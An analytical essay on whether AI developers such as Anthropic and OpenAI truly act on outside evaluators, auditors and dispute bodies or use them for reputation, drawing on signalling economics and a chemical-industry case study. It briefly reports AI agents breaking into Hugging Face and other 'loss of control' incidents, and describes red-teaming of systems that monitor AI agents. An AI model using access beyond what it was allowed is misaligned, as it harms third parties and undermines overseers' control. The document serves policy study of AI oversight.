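# Do AI Developers Rely on Outside Auditors and Dispute Bodies, or Use Them for Show?

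## The outside bodies AI developers use, and why their use is ambiguous

Companies that build advanced AI systems do most of their safety testing themselves, but they also have other organisations check the work. Nonprofit laboratories test models before release, and reviewers examine the company's own risk estimates. Since 2026, a few outside researchers have worked inside the companies. "Outside body" here means any organisation that the developer does not control and that audits, evaluates, reviews or hears complaints about it. The best-documented arrangements involve two American companies, Anthropic (maker of the Claude models) and OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT).

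Outsiders can't easily tell whether using these outside bodies changes what a developer does, because a company that only wants to look interested in hearing about its mistakes can hire the same evaluator and publish much the same announcement as one that is.

### The kinds of outside body

The oldest arrangement is testing before release. OpenAI says it began giving outside teams early versions of its models with the launch of GPT-4 in 2023. SecureBio, a nonprofit that measures what models can do in biology, recently tested OpenAI's Astra model before its public release. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days. SecureBio narrowed its assessment to fit, but ended up with four. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, independent evaluations often need 20 business days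 or more.

Other bodies review risk reports, in which a developer sets out how dangerous it thinks its models are and why it considers the danger acceptable. The reviewer mainly judges the developer's argument. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that also tests models, reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, publishing one review on 20 October and the other on 5 November. In an earlier review, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR asked whether Anthropic had given enough evidence for each major claim, and tried to mark every place where its own conclusions drew on evidence the public could not see. There was a fair amount of such evidence, because the report under review relied on internal test suites and an internal survey of model use and included only summaries of the results.

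An embedded evaluator is an outside evaluator whose staff temporarily work inside a developer's offices and systems. In early 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. METR (2026) reported several new vulnerabilities, some of them since patched, and judged that none severely undermined the main claims of Anthropic's risk report at the time. A METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, later ran a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI.

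Sometimes a law requires the audit. New York City forbids employers to use automated hiring software unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. That duty falls on the employer, who may not have built the software. At the end of September 2026, NPR found that no law required outside evaluation for developers of the most capable models, although the European Union's AI Act recommends it.

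Dispute bodies decide individual complaints or disagreements, and their decisions may or may not be binding. Meta, which develops AI models and runs social networks, set up the Oversight Board in 2020 to hear appeals over posts on Facebook and Instagram. Meta promised to carry out the Board's rulings on individual posts, but the Board's wider policy recommendations are not binding.

Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, apply auditors' older terms to AI. A company conducts a first-party audit of its own products. A business partner conducts a second-party audit to check that the company has kept to a contract. An ostensibly independent body engaged for the purpose conducts a third-party audit. The terms are unclear in the case that matters most, when the company hires and pays a consultant. Some people call that consultant a third party, while others say the payment disqualifies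 the consultant from counting as external oversight at all. Raji and colleagues conclude that one has to look at the particular arrangement. That seems right for AI developers too, since "independent evaluator" in a press release could describe almost any of the cases above.

### What happened in 2026

Embedded evaluation went from a three-week experiment to a public promise in about six months:

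- In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models. Outside researchers later investigated.
- On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let independent evaluators work permanently inside the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same.
- On 29 September, six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which includes a clause on independent evaluation.
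- On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had given METR employee-level access.
- On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

Amodei made his pledge in an essay calling on the industry to slow down. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) describes the essay's three-step plan. First, every leading developer would give independent evaluators permanent, employee-level access. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed itself to the first step at once, whatever its rivals did. The evaluators would have the same access as the company's own risk-assessment teams, and the right to publish without Anthropic's editorial control.

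Altman's much shorter answer, printed by India.com in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk support Anthropic CEO's call to pace AI development* (2026), was that evaluators with "employee-like access" were a great idea, that OpenAI would do the same, and that it would have more to share soon. He gave no date and did not define "employee-like", so people could later dispute whether OpenAI had kept its word.

The Accord came 17 days later. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* lists the signatories as executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign. The one-page text describes four layers of control. A company sets up internal controls on what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and an internal team checks that the controls work. An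 "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the safeguards operate as they should, and an independent board committee receives the reports. President Trump called the agreement "morally binding". Nobody can enforce it in court, though the possibility of turning it into law was left open. The clause on evaluators, as reported, does not specify who picks the evaluator, what the evaluator may see or whether it may publish.

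By November, OpenAI had outstanding commitments under the Accord and a more demanding pledge that Altman had made on 12 September. It presented its four agreements as support for the Accord commitments. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found that claim plausible but thought the agreements fell short of Altman's pledge. Several safety researchers made the same complaint in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Both the complaint and the reply could be fair, since a first phase can be smaller than the eventual programme, but a company can also call something a first phase without a firm plan for a second.

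### Genuine reliance, compliance signalling and deference

Genuine reliance means that a developer lets an outside body's findings change its decisions. Compliance signalling means that a developer uses an outside body mainly to appear accountable or to satisfy a rule, with little effect on its decisions.

The first definition is hard to apply because it depends on the decision a developer "would otherwise have made". Nobody outside the company can observe what it would have decided without the reviewer, and people inside may not be sure either. Observers can instead hope to measure deference, meaning how often a developer acts on findings it did not already agree with, how far it follows them, and what it gives up to do so.

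Suppose a reviewer makes ten recommendations, seven of which the developer had already planned to carry out. The developer carries out those seven and one other. The compliance rate is 80 per cent, but the reviewer changed the outcome in only one of the three cases where the two sides disagreed. A measure of the reviewer's influence should also account for partial compliance, such as a one-week delay where the reviewer wanted two months, and for the cost of each change, because rewording a paragraph and postponing a product launch would otherwise each count as one accepted recommendation.

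Deference is an incomplete measure of reliance. A developer that expects a tough reviewer may fix its problems before the review begins. The reviewer has then had an effect, but no recorded disagreement shows it.

Most cases also probably fall between genuine reliance and compliance signalling. A company's safety researchers may want an evaluator's findings while its communications staff want the announcement and its lawyers want evidence of care in case of a lawsuit, and all of them can support the same contract. Amodei has come close to conceding the general point about motives. In an exchange that Mowshowitz describes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the policy advocate Nathan Calvin listed decisions that made him doubt Anthropic's commitment to safety. Amodei answered with a list of decisions that had disadvantaged the company, such as delaying its Mythos model, and observed that one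 could suggest an ulterior motive for each. Mowshowitz did not think any of them was a scheme, but he thought other considerations had forced several of them.

A single company can also fall at different points on the scale in different areas. OpenAI gave SecureBio four business days with Astra, then about two months later agreed to have a six-person Apollo team work inside the company for four months. The short test may have been for show and the long stay serious, but the difference could also arise because a pre-release test has to fit a launch date and an embedded assessment does not. Anthropic gives METR far wider access than it gives SecureBio, and explains that its other partnerships are at an early stage, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. A single verdict on either company would hide most of what an observer wants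 to know.

### Audit-washing

People suspected companies of using auditors for show before the current evaluators existed. Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu named this "audit-washing" in *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (2022), a paper for the German Marshall Fund, a policy institute. They modelled the term on "greenwashing", which means advertising environmental virtue without the conduct to match. Governments were then starting to propose audits as a remedy for biased or faulty algorithms. Goodman and Trehu warned that an inadequate audit, or one without clear standards, gives false assurance and lets the company take credit for being audited while the harmful practice continues.

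Audit-washing differs slightly from compliance signalling because it does not require bad intentions. If a developer commissions a weak audit and sincerely believes the result, it misleads the public just as a cynical developer would.

A company can use outside evaluation for show without making a false statement. Raji and colleagues give the example of Clearview AI, which sells facial recognition. Clearview advertised perfect accuracy across all demographic groups, citing an American Civil Liberties Union test method. Even if that figure was correct, accuracy was only part of the controversy. Clearview also faced legal action in several jurisdictions over where it had obtained its pictures of faces, which an accuracy test does not address. An AI developer would be doing the same if it publicised an outside test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon when the open question is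 whether the company can control its own agents.

Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) raise the same worry about AI safety in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, where they argue that internal auditing "easily becomes safety-washing". They consider external audits better if credible standards exist, but they do not trust the industry to write those standards. In NPR's reporting a year later, evaluators said there were still no standards for how they work with developers or for what their reports include. This lack of standards makes audit-washing easy, but it does not show how often audit-washing happens, since developers acting in good faith in 2026 also had no agreed standard to follow.

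### One invitation, three readings

A developer's decision to invite an outside evaluator reveals little about its motives, as OpenAI's November agreements show. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes a single blog post in which the company gave several reasons for the agreements. Assessors might "uncover failures we may not have anticipated", public reports would give people a clearer view of how laboratories manage risk, and the assessments would support OpenAI's commitments under the Accord. A somewhat suspicious reader could take these to mean that OpenAI wanted the findings, a better reputation and a way to head off regulation.

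There is decent evidence that developers want the findings. OpenAI's agents had just done something the company had not planned for, which gave it a practical reason to want outside scrutiny. Goodfire, one of the four assessors, will study models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, which would be an odd choice if OpenAI wanted only publicity. Anthropic's patches after METR's exercise in the spring are weak evidence of the same thing, because the flaws they addressed did not undermine the company's main safety claims, and Anthropic could accept them without retracting anything important.

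The evidence that the companies are acting to protect their reputations is mostly their timing. Amodei published his pledge three days after an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned in public and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* notes that both had confidentially filed to go public, and that critics have sometimes dismissed such warnings from AI executives as marketing. OpenAI announced its agreements in the week that California sued it. According to ITPro, the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face break-in just one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". But this timing is weak evidence, because an accident can both embarrass a company and persuade it that it needs outside help. A sincere company and a cynical one would therefore both tend to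 act right after a scandal.

Observers agreed on the facts of the November announcement but interpreted it differently. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected to OpenAI's control over the assessments, and found it perhaps most telling that OpenAI and the assessors called them "collaborations". ITPro took the reference to the Accord as an admission that political pressure had forced OpenAI to act. Mowshowitz wrote that nobody was forcing OpenAI to do anything, and was glad that the company had chosen credible partners. "Forced" seems too strong for an agreement that no court can enforce, but a company that has signed a document at the White House while politicians discuss urgent regulation is under some pressure.

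That pressure is the basis for interpreting the use of outside evaluators as a way to avoid regulation. Reuters reported that AI companies were presenting these evaluators as a guardrail that would make development safe without slowing it, and an industry that already has inspectors can tell legislators that it needs no law. But The Decoder describes an Anthropic proposal that would require large developers to hire at least one independent evaluator with no financial ties to them, under a rating and assignment system meant to stop companies from choosing the most lenient one. A developer trying to escape compulsory oversight would be unlikely to propose this. It might, however, prefer a federal rule it could already meet to a set of state laws it could not predict. According to Mowshowitz, an Anthropic draft bill that leaked in the autumn would have overridden significant parts of state law.

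## When using an outside reviewer tells an observer anything: costly signals and cheap talk

OpenAI's November agreements can be read in several ways because a developer that wanted the findings and one that wanted the publicity would both have had reason to sign. Economists have studied this kind of problem since the 1970s, mostly with job applicants or governments rather than AI companies. Their basic answer is that an act shows which of two kinds of people someone is only if the other kind would not find it worthwhile.

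### Spence's condition

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) uses a small example to show how an employer can learn about applicants' ability from their education, even though ability only shows after hiring. Some applicants are worth 1 to the employer and others are worth 2. An amount of education y costs the weaker applicants y and the stronger ones y/2, counting time and effort as well as money. The employer pays 2 to anyone whose education reaches a threshold y\*, and 1 to everyone else. Weaker applicants won't get that much education if 2 − y\* is less than 1, and stronger applicants will if 2 − y\*/2 is more than 1. Both conditions hold when y\* is between 1 and 2. At a threshold of 1.5, for example, reaching it raises pay by 1 but costs a weaker applicant 1.5 and a stronger one 0.75. Education doesn't make anyone more productive in this example, and it informs the employer only because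 reaching the threshold would cost weaker applicants more than they would gain.

Suppose some developers are genuine, meaning they let outside findings change their decisions, and others are performers, which use outside bodies for show. Let B be the value to a developer of being believed, through easier recruitment, lighter regulation or a higher share price. An act separates the two kinds if it costs the genuine developer less than B and the performer more than B. Economists call such an act a costly signal. If both kinds act alike, they are said to pool, and an observer can't tell from the act which kind a developer is. An expensive review doesn't separate them if it costs both the same. If B is 10, both would use a review that costs 8, and neither would use one that costs 12.

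Suppose B is still 10 and a light review, with a few days of testing and a short summary, costs either kind of developer 2. Both would gain 8, so both commission it. Now suppose a review whose author is free to publish bad findings costs the genuine developer 4 and the performer 13. The genuine developer still gains 6, but the performer would lose 3, so it declines.

The costs differ because of what the reviewer may find. Suppose the fee and staff time come to 3 for either kind of developer. The genuine developer has a 10 per cent chance of a serious bad finding, which would do damage of 10, mainly embarrassment, since it would have wanted to fix the problem anyway. This adds an expected cost of 1. The performer has neglected more, so its chance is 50 per cent, and the damage would be 20 because it must choose between a repair it did not want and public exposure. This adds 10. Nobody has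 measured these quantities for a real developer, but the example shows how easily a tough review can stop being informative. If the contract lets the developer remove the worst passages before publication, and this cuts the damage from a bad finding by 60 per cent, the performer's total cost falls from 13 to 7. It then accepts the review too, and the announcement looks the same as before.

The review also stops distinguishing developers that rely on it from those that use it for show if being believed becomes valuable enough. If that value, B, is 15, the performer accepts even the version without redactions. Anthropic and OpenAI have both filed to go public, and a company about to sell shares probably gains more than usual from looking well run.

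Spence described another outcome in which everybody gets the education and employers learn nothing from it. Suppose employers assume that anyone below a certain level of education is weak and that anyone above it is average. With equal numbers of each kind, people above that level earn 1.5 and everyone else earns 1, so both kinds get the education as long as it costs the weaker ones less than 0.5. The same could happen with AI evaluation. If legislators and journalists come to expect an outside evaluator at every leading developer, a company would need one to avoid looking worse than its competitors, but would no longer stand out for having it.

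Separating genuine developers from performers requires a difference in costs, but it also requires an available option that only the genuine ones would find worth taking. In Spence's example, if applicants could buy only one unit of education or three, three would cost the stronger applicants more than they gained, and one would not distinguish them from the weaker ones. An AI developer might be in the same position if its only options were a four-day test and permanent, unrestricted access. A genuine developer could reasonably turn down the permanent access and settle for the test, and it would then look like a performer. Once a review is harsh enough to keep performers away, making it harsher might find more problems, but it doesn't improve the sorting.

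Spence assumed a market with many senders who each appear too rarely to build a reputation for honesty. That assumption fits AI companies badly, because the leading developers are few and make announcements often. Observers can learn from their record as well as from the cost of a single act, so the strict condition is somewhat too pessimistic for them.

### How far one sign should move an estimate

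Accepting a tough review is imperfect evidence that a developer is genuine. A performer may accept because it overrates its own models, and a genuine developer may refuse because it is short of staff. Suppose that 90 per cent of genuine developers and 30 per cent of performers accept, and that an observer initially puts the chance that a developer is genuine at 40 per cent. Out of 100 developers, 36 of the 40 genuine ones and 18 of the 60 performers accept. Since 36 of the 54 that accept are genuine, the observer's estimate for a developer that accepts rises from 40 to about 67 per cent.

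The likelihood ratio gives the same answer more quickly. It is the probability of the evidence if reliance is genuine divided by its probability if reliance is for show, which here is 90 divided by 30, or 3. Multiplying the starting odds of 2 to 3 by 3 gives odds of 2 to 1, or 67 per cent, that reliance is genuine.

With these numbers, a refusal would move the estimate further. Only 4 genuine developers refuse, compared with 42 performers, so the chance that a refusing developer is genuine drops to about 9 per cent. But outsiders mostly hear about acceptances, because a company has much more reason to announce an agreement than a refusal.

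If a law compels every developer to accept the review, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the estimate stays at 40 per cent. The developer's consent no longer reveals its attitude, although anything it does beyond the legal minimum still might. The review may still be well worth having because it may uncover dangers.

The estimate depends heavily on how many performers accept. If 60 per cent do, it rises only to 50 per cent. An observer impressed by an invitation to an evaluator should therefore ask how hard it would have been for a performer to issue the same one.

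### Safety pledges as cheap talk

Amodei and Altman gave up almost nothing by making their September pledges. Cheap talk is a statement that someone can make without giving anything up and that nobody can check. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) gives the standard analysis. A well-informed sender makes a statement, and a receiver then takes an action that affects them both. When their interests differ, the sender reveals at most a range that contains the truth. Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected mistakes in the proof, but the theorem still holds.

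Vague statements can be credible when precise ones are not. Suppose a developer's safety is equally likely to be any level from 0 to 100, and the developer wants the public to think it 10 points safer than it is. If the public believed exact figures, every developer would add 10. If the public then subtracted 10, every developer would add 20. But suppose developers can only say "below 30" or "above 30", and the public assumes the middle of the band, 15 or 65. A developer at 20 wants the public to believe 30. The truth leads the public to believe 15 and a lie leads it to believe 65, which is further from 30, so the developer tells the truth. The line falls at 30 because a developer at exactly that level is indifferent between the two statements. If developers want to exaggerate by 25 points or more, even these two statements are no longer credible.

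A developer's assurances alone are informative only if it doesn't want too much trust. It might not if, for instance, customers would otherwise rely on a model for work it can't do and then blame the company. But a developer that uses outside oversight for show probably wants the public to believe it takes oversight seriously regardless of the truth, in which case its assurances on that question carry no information.

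*Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) rejects two extreme views among economists: that nobody has a reason to tell the truth when talk is free, and that talking reliably leads people to an efficient outcome. In its first example, a firm wants to give an able applicant a demanding job and a less able applicant an easy one, and each applicant prefers the job that suits her ability. The applicant can simply state her ability, and the firm can believe her. Farrell and Rabin call such a message self-signalling because the speaker would want the listener to believe it only if it were true. In the second example, every applicant wants the demanding job, so the firm learns nothing from the same statement.

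A pledge to welcome outside evaluators is like the second example, because developers that use evaluators for show also want the public to believe their pledges. Developers and evaluators do share some narrower interests. For example, neither gains if the evaluator's software fails to connect to the model, so the evaluator can normally trust the developer's technical instructions.

Farrell and Rabin call a promise about future conduct self-committing if the speaker would want to keep it once others believed it. Under Amodei's proposal that the industry slow down together, a developer's promise to slow down is self-committing if every developer would rather slow down provided the others do, but empty if every developer would rather race whatever the others do. The game theorist Robert Aumann objected that even in the first case, someone who does not intend to cooperate would still like the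 others to, and so would make the same promise. Farrell and Rabin see the force of this objection but suspect that talking would help a good deal anyway. Anthropic promised to admit evaluators whatever its rivals did, so the case for believing self-committing promises applies more to the joint slowdown than to the evaluators.

Cheap talk can also inform an observer when the speaker gives something up by it. *On the Empirical Content of Cheap-Talk Signaling* (Backus, Blake and Tadelis, 2019) examined millions of online bargaining exchanges and found that items listed at multiples of $100 drew offers 8 to 12 per cent lower, but were 15 to 25 per cent more likely to sell. Any seller can type a round number, but a patient seller would not want the lower offers that come with it. A developer that volunteers bad news about itself similarly gives something up. OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging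 Face break-in is a doubtful case, because the victim was another company and the news might have come out anyway.

A statement that outsiders can check is no longer cheap talk in the strict sense. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* distinguishes the cheap-talk tradition of Crawford and Sobel from work on "verifiable disclosure" that Grossman and Milgrom began in 1981, in which a sender can withhold information but can't lie. Silence can then be informative, because if developers with good test results publish them, the public will suspect that the silent ones have worse results. The best of the silent ones then have a reason to publish too, and so on until only the worst stay silent. This process stops early if some developers have honest reasons for silence, such as not wanting to describe a dangerous capability.

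Of the two September pledges, Amodei's is easier for outsiders to check. His terms on access and publication were specific enough that anyone who learns what the eventual contract says can compare it with the pledge, while Altman's were too vague for that. A developer using outside review only for show could have made either pledge, but Amodei's left Anthropic more exposed to a charge of breaking its word.

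Before the 2024 US election, Brundage judged in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment* that AI companies' earlier voluntary commitments to the White House had not achieved credibility, citing public distrust and policymakers' strong interest in going further. That is evidence about whether people believed the companies, which may have little to do with whether the companies kept their commitments. Rosenstock (2023) offers a more useful test in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, where a statement of ethical commitment signals intent only if the companies that make it also reliably behave ethically. Rosenstock counts agreeing to an independent audit as a signal too, and asks how easily a company could send any given signal without the conduct that should accompany it.

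### Four ways to put a cost on a commitment

A promise is more credible if breaking it would hurt whoever made it. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways that governments make their promises credible. A leader can tie hands by making a public commitment that domestic audiences will punish them for abandoning, or sink costs by spending money at the outset, for example on mobilising troops. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either method. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, replied that mobilising troops both costs money immediately and improves the chance of winning a war. Bluffing becomes possible when the model includes both effects. Most audit arrangements also combine several kinds of cost, so Fearon's no-bluffing result probably doesn't apply to them.

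Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, sorted such costs by whether the sender bears them now or later and whether their size depends on the sender keeping its word. Fearon's methods cover two of the four combinations, and Quek named the others installment costs and reducible costs. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied all four to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023). Its examples concern AI policy in general, but each mechanism has a counterpart in an audit arrangement.

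| Mechanism | When the developer pays | Example from CSET | Counterpart in an audit arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its word | Public commitments to test and evaluate models | A published promise that the evaluator may report without approval |
| Sunk costs | Now, whatever happens | Large investments in testing facilities | An advance fee, or secure rooms and accounts for outside staff |
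| Installment costs | Later, whatever happens | Sustained verification of AI systems | Staff time spent every month on an embedded evaluator's questions |
| Reducible costs | Now, with some of it recoverable later | Investments in models that people can interpret more easily | A deposit that the developer gets back after fixing what the reviewer found |

The advance fee and the monthly staff time cost a genuine developer and one using the reviewer for show about the same. These costs can distinguish the two only if the genuine developer gains more from being believed, and it may gain less. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers how the United States could assure rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. An aggressive state gains more from giving that assurance than a restrained one does, because it also gains the chance to attack later,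 so it will pay any sunk cost that a restrained state would pay. A developer that hopes to cut corners undisturbed has a similar reason to pay for a reviewer. The analogy is loose, because the paper concerns a state that might become too powerful to punish, whereas courts and regulators can still punish a company.

Costs that depend on later conduct are more promising. Suppose that breaking a published promise would cost a developer 20, and that the genuine developer has a 5 per cent chance of breaking it and the performer a 60 per cent chance. Their expected costs are then 1 and 12, so if B is 10, only the genuine developer's cost is below it. This works only if somebody notices the breach and the penalty follows. A vague promise does not meet the first condition, because the developer can deny that it broke anything.

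With installment costs, the developer may stop paying, so Quek suggests that it may also need to tie its hands. Anthropic has called its evaluators' access permanent, but by the end of 2026 it had paid only the first installments, so the arrangement should become better evidence the longer it lasts. The deposit in the last row adapts Patell and Guest's idea of a state placing assets in escrow and forfeiting them if it breaks its commitment. They consider reducible costs among the more promising mechanisms but admit that such schemes have little precedent.

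Quek also tested how the four mechanisms affect people's beliefs, in experiments with 1,707 American adults in 2017. Participants read that one country had threatened another over territory, with a signal that cost 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. They then rated how likely the threatening country was to carry out the threat. All four mechanisms raised credibility when the cost was high, but only reducible costs did so when the cost was low. The participants were members of the public judging imaginary countries, so the results may not transfer to AI companies. The experiments also measured persuasion, which is what a developer using reviewers for show wants to achieve, and a mechanism could persuade people without distinguishing that developer from one that relies on reviewers.

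Even a signal that observers interpret correctly can go out of date. Patell and Guest point out that most signalling models treat the sender's character as fixed, although governments change personnel and people change their aims. Companies change too, so an agreement that revealed a genuine commitment when the developer signed it may reveal much less after the company replaces its chief executive or goes public.

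### British companies after audits became voluntary

A change in British law created something close to an experiment on whether choosing an audit informs outsiders. Until 2003, the law required certain small private companies to have their accounts audited, and from 2004 they could decide for themselves. Lennox and Pittman, in *Voluntary audits versus mandatory audits* (2011), used the change to separate two effects that normally occur together. An audit gives lenders some assurance that the accounts are right, and choosing to have one may also reveal something about the company.

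Lennox describes the design in ISCA's *Voluntary Versus Mandatory audits*, an article for Singapore's accountants. Of the 5,139 companies in the sample, 3,440 (67 per cent) kept the audit in the first voluntary year and 1,699 dropped it. The companies that kept it were audited in both years, so lenders had the same assurance as before and learned only that these companies had chosen to be audited. Their credit ratings improved, even after Lennox and Pittman controlled for changes in the economy and in the companies' size and performance.

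Ratings fell significantly at the companies that dropped the audit. This half of the result is harder to interpret, because those companies both lost the assurance and revealed that they did not want it. Their earlier spending suggests that they were already buying as little auditing as the law allowed. In 2003, when all the companies had to be audited, those that would later drop the audit paid an average of £4,270 for it, against £5,680 among those that would keep it. The gap remained after controlling for company size and audit firm.

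The same review of an AI developer can be more informative if the developer was free to refuse it. Lennox sets this against the usual argument for mandatory audits, that companies left to themselves will buy too few because many of the people who benefit don't pay for them. That argument looks strong for AI, where many of the people at risk from a dangerous model have no dealings with the company that built it. A legislator might reasonably make reviews mandatory to get more of them, even though a developer's agreement to be reviewed would then no longer be a signal.

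The British evidence doesn't show that choosing an audit proves good character. Lennox and Pittman measured how credit-rating agencies reacted to that choice, and the agencies could have been too generous. *The Demand for Audit in Private Firms* (2013), which also used British data, found that companies were more likely to buy a voluntary audit if they were riskier or wanted to raise capital. Both findings can be true, since a risky company has more to gain from reassuring lenders. But they make it harder to treat the choice as a simple mark of quality, especially for AI developers, which are risky and short of capital. AI evaluations also vary far more from one contract to the next than company audits do, so choosing one should by itself count for less.

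### Rich developers and honest refusals

Leading AI developers can afford almost any evaluator's fee, so the fee does little to separate genuine developers from performers. A sum that would deter a small company means little to one that is about to sell shares to the public. Bad findings can still separate the two, because the damage they do can grow with the company. Suppose the stakes in the earlier example double, so that B is 20 and a bad finding costs the performer 40 and the genuine developer 20, while the fee and staff time stay at 3. The tough review now costs the performer 23 and the genuine developer 5, so it still separates them. Wealth is more of a problem if the developer can use it to soften the consequences, by hiring lawyers to negotiate redactions or by shopping around for a lenient reviewer.

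A sincere developer may also turn down a review for good reasons. Brundage notes that disclosing the information needed to show that an AI system is harmless may compromise security, privacy or intellectual property, and CSET also describes a tension between transparency and security. An evaluator with deep access is one more person who could leak a model or lose a laptop. Rosenstock adds that an expensive signal might be incompatible with commercial success against competitors. A developer could want outside scrutiny and still fear that the delay would let a less careful rival get ahead.

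If honest refusals are common, an observer learns less from either acceptance or refusal. Suppose 40 per cent of genuine developers decline the tough review, instead of 10 per cent, and performers behave as before. Acceptance then raises the estimated chance that a developer is genuine from 40 to 57 per cent, instead of 67. Refusal lowers it to 28 per cent, instead of 9, so refusal is still a bad sign but far from proof.

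A developer that uses outside review for show can also cite security as its reason for declining a review, so it helps to look at what it offers instead. Brundage suggests that neutral auditors could confirm particular claims without passing on all the evidence, and that companies could share information in stages as trust builds. He also cites rival governments' inspections of each other's nuclear weapons facilities, and routine chemical factory inspections that protect trade secrets. Those arrangements took years of research and diplomacy, and AI developers have had much less time. Still, a developer mainly worried about leaks should be willing to let vetted evaluators work on its own premises and machines. If it rejects that too and proposes no other way for an outsider to report bad news, security becomes a less convincing explanation.

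## Setting a starting estimate from other industries and from the law

A likelihood ratio can only adjust an estimate that the observer already has. In the earlier example, a company's acceptance of a tough review raised an estimate of 40 per cent to 67. The same evidence would raise 10 per cent to only 25, and 60 per cent to 82. An observer who picks the starting figure after reading about one company will probably pick one that suits what they already think of it. It is safer to look first at the base rate, meaning how companies in general have behaved after making similar promises.

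Researchers have measured whether companies that join a voluntary scheme then behave better than companies that don't, but nobody seems to have counted how many companies that adopt outside oversight let it change their decisions. Several of the best studies concern pollution, because many American factories have had to report their toxic emissions to the government since 1987. These studies can compare thousands of factories that do much the same work every year, whereas there are perhaps half a dozen leading AI developers, and their models change every few months. There is also no public register of how often a model escapes its developer's control. The percentages from factories therefore don't apply to AI, but the conditions under which joining a scheme led to real change might.

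### Decoupling

Organisations often set up a structure and then make little use of it. Meyer and Rowan (1977) gave the standard explanation in *Institutionalized Organizations*. They argued that many formal structures have little to do with the demands of the work. People expect a proper organisation to have, say, a personnel department or a safety committee, and organisations that meet the expectation gain legitimacy, resources and a better chance of survival, whether or not the structure helps them do their job. But such expectations often conflict with the work. Enforcing all of them would disrupt operations, and openly refusing would lose support, so organisations keep the structure and let daily practice differ from it. Meyer and Rowan called this decoupling.

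Suppose an AI developer gives an outside evaluator a desk, a set of accounts and a monthly meeting with its policy staff, but the product managers who set launch dates never see the evaluator's findings. This can happen without anyone planning it, since the policy staff may be sincere and the product managers may not know they should wait. Asking people at the company about their motives would therefore reveal little. It would be more useful to find out whether anyone who can delay a launch reads what the evaluator writes.

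Meyer and Rowan also expected decoupled organisations to avoid close inspection, since an inspector would notice the gap between their formal procedures and what they actually do. Adopting an audit for show is therefore risky unless the organisation can keep it superficial, for example by having the auditor check that a procedure exists but not whether anyone follows it.

### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

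The American chemical industry offers a fairly close parallel to the AI companies' promises. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the public blamed the whole industry. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent. In October 1989 its trade association created Responsible Care, which all members had to adopt. The programme had ten guiding principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices.

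The codes required companies to have certain procedures but set no limit on pollution. A company could meet the requirement to keep reducing waste by redesigning a production line or by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress every year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. No outsider had to verify the report. One of the association's board members called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

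In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether members cleaned up faster than other chemical companies. Their data came from the government's emissions register for 1987 to 1996 and covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies. Of these companies, 130 were members in 1990 and 160 by 1996. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with the amount expected for its size and branch of the industry.

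Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to join Responsible Care, and members then improved more slowly than non-members. The difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, although that test relied on only the few companies that joined or left during the period. They warned against concluding that Responsible Care had made its members worse, but were more confident that it had not made them better.

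One possible innocent explanation is that members reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier than they were. Another is that the programme pushed non-members to improve by drawing attention to them. The whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully have advertised a large reduction that it would have made anyway.

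King and Lenox describe such a programme as a possible "smoke screen". Companies would otherwise have responded to public anger in different ways, and outsiders could have learned something about each company from its response, but a common code makes them look alike. The White House Accord might have a similar effect, since all six signatories agreed to the same clause on independent evaluators.

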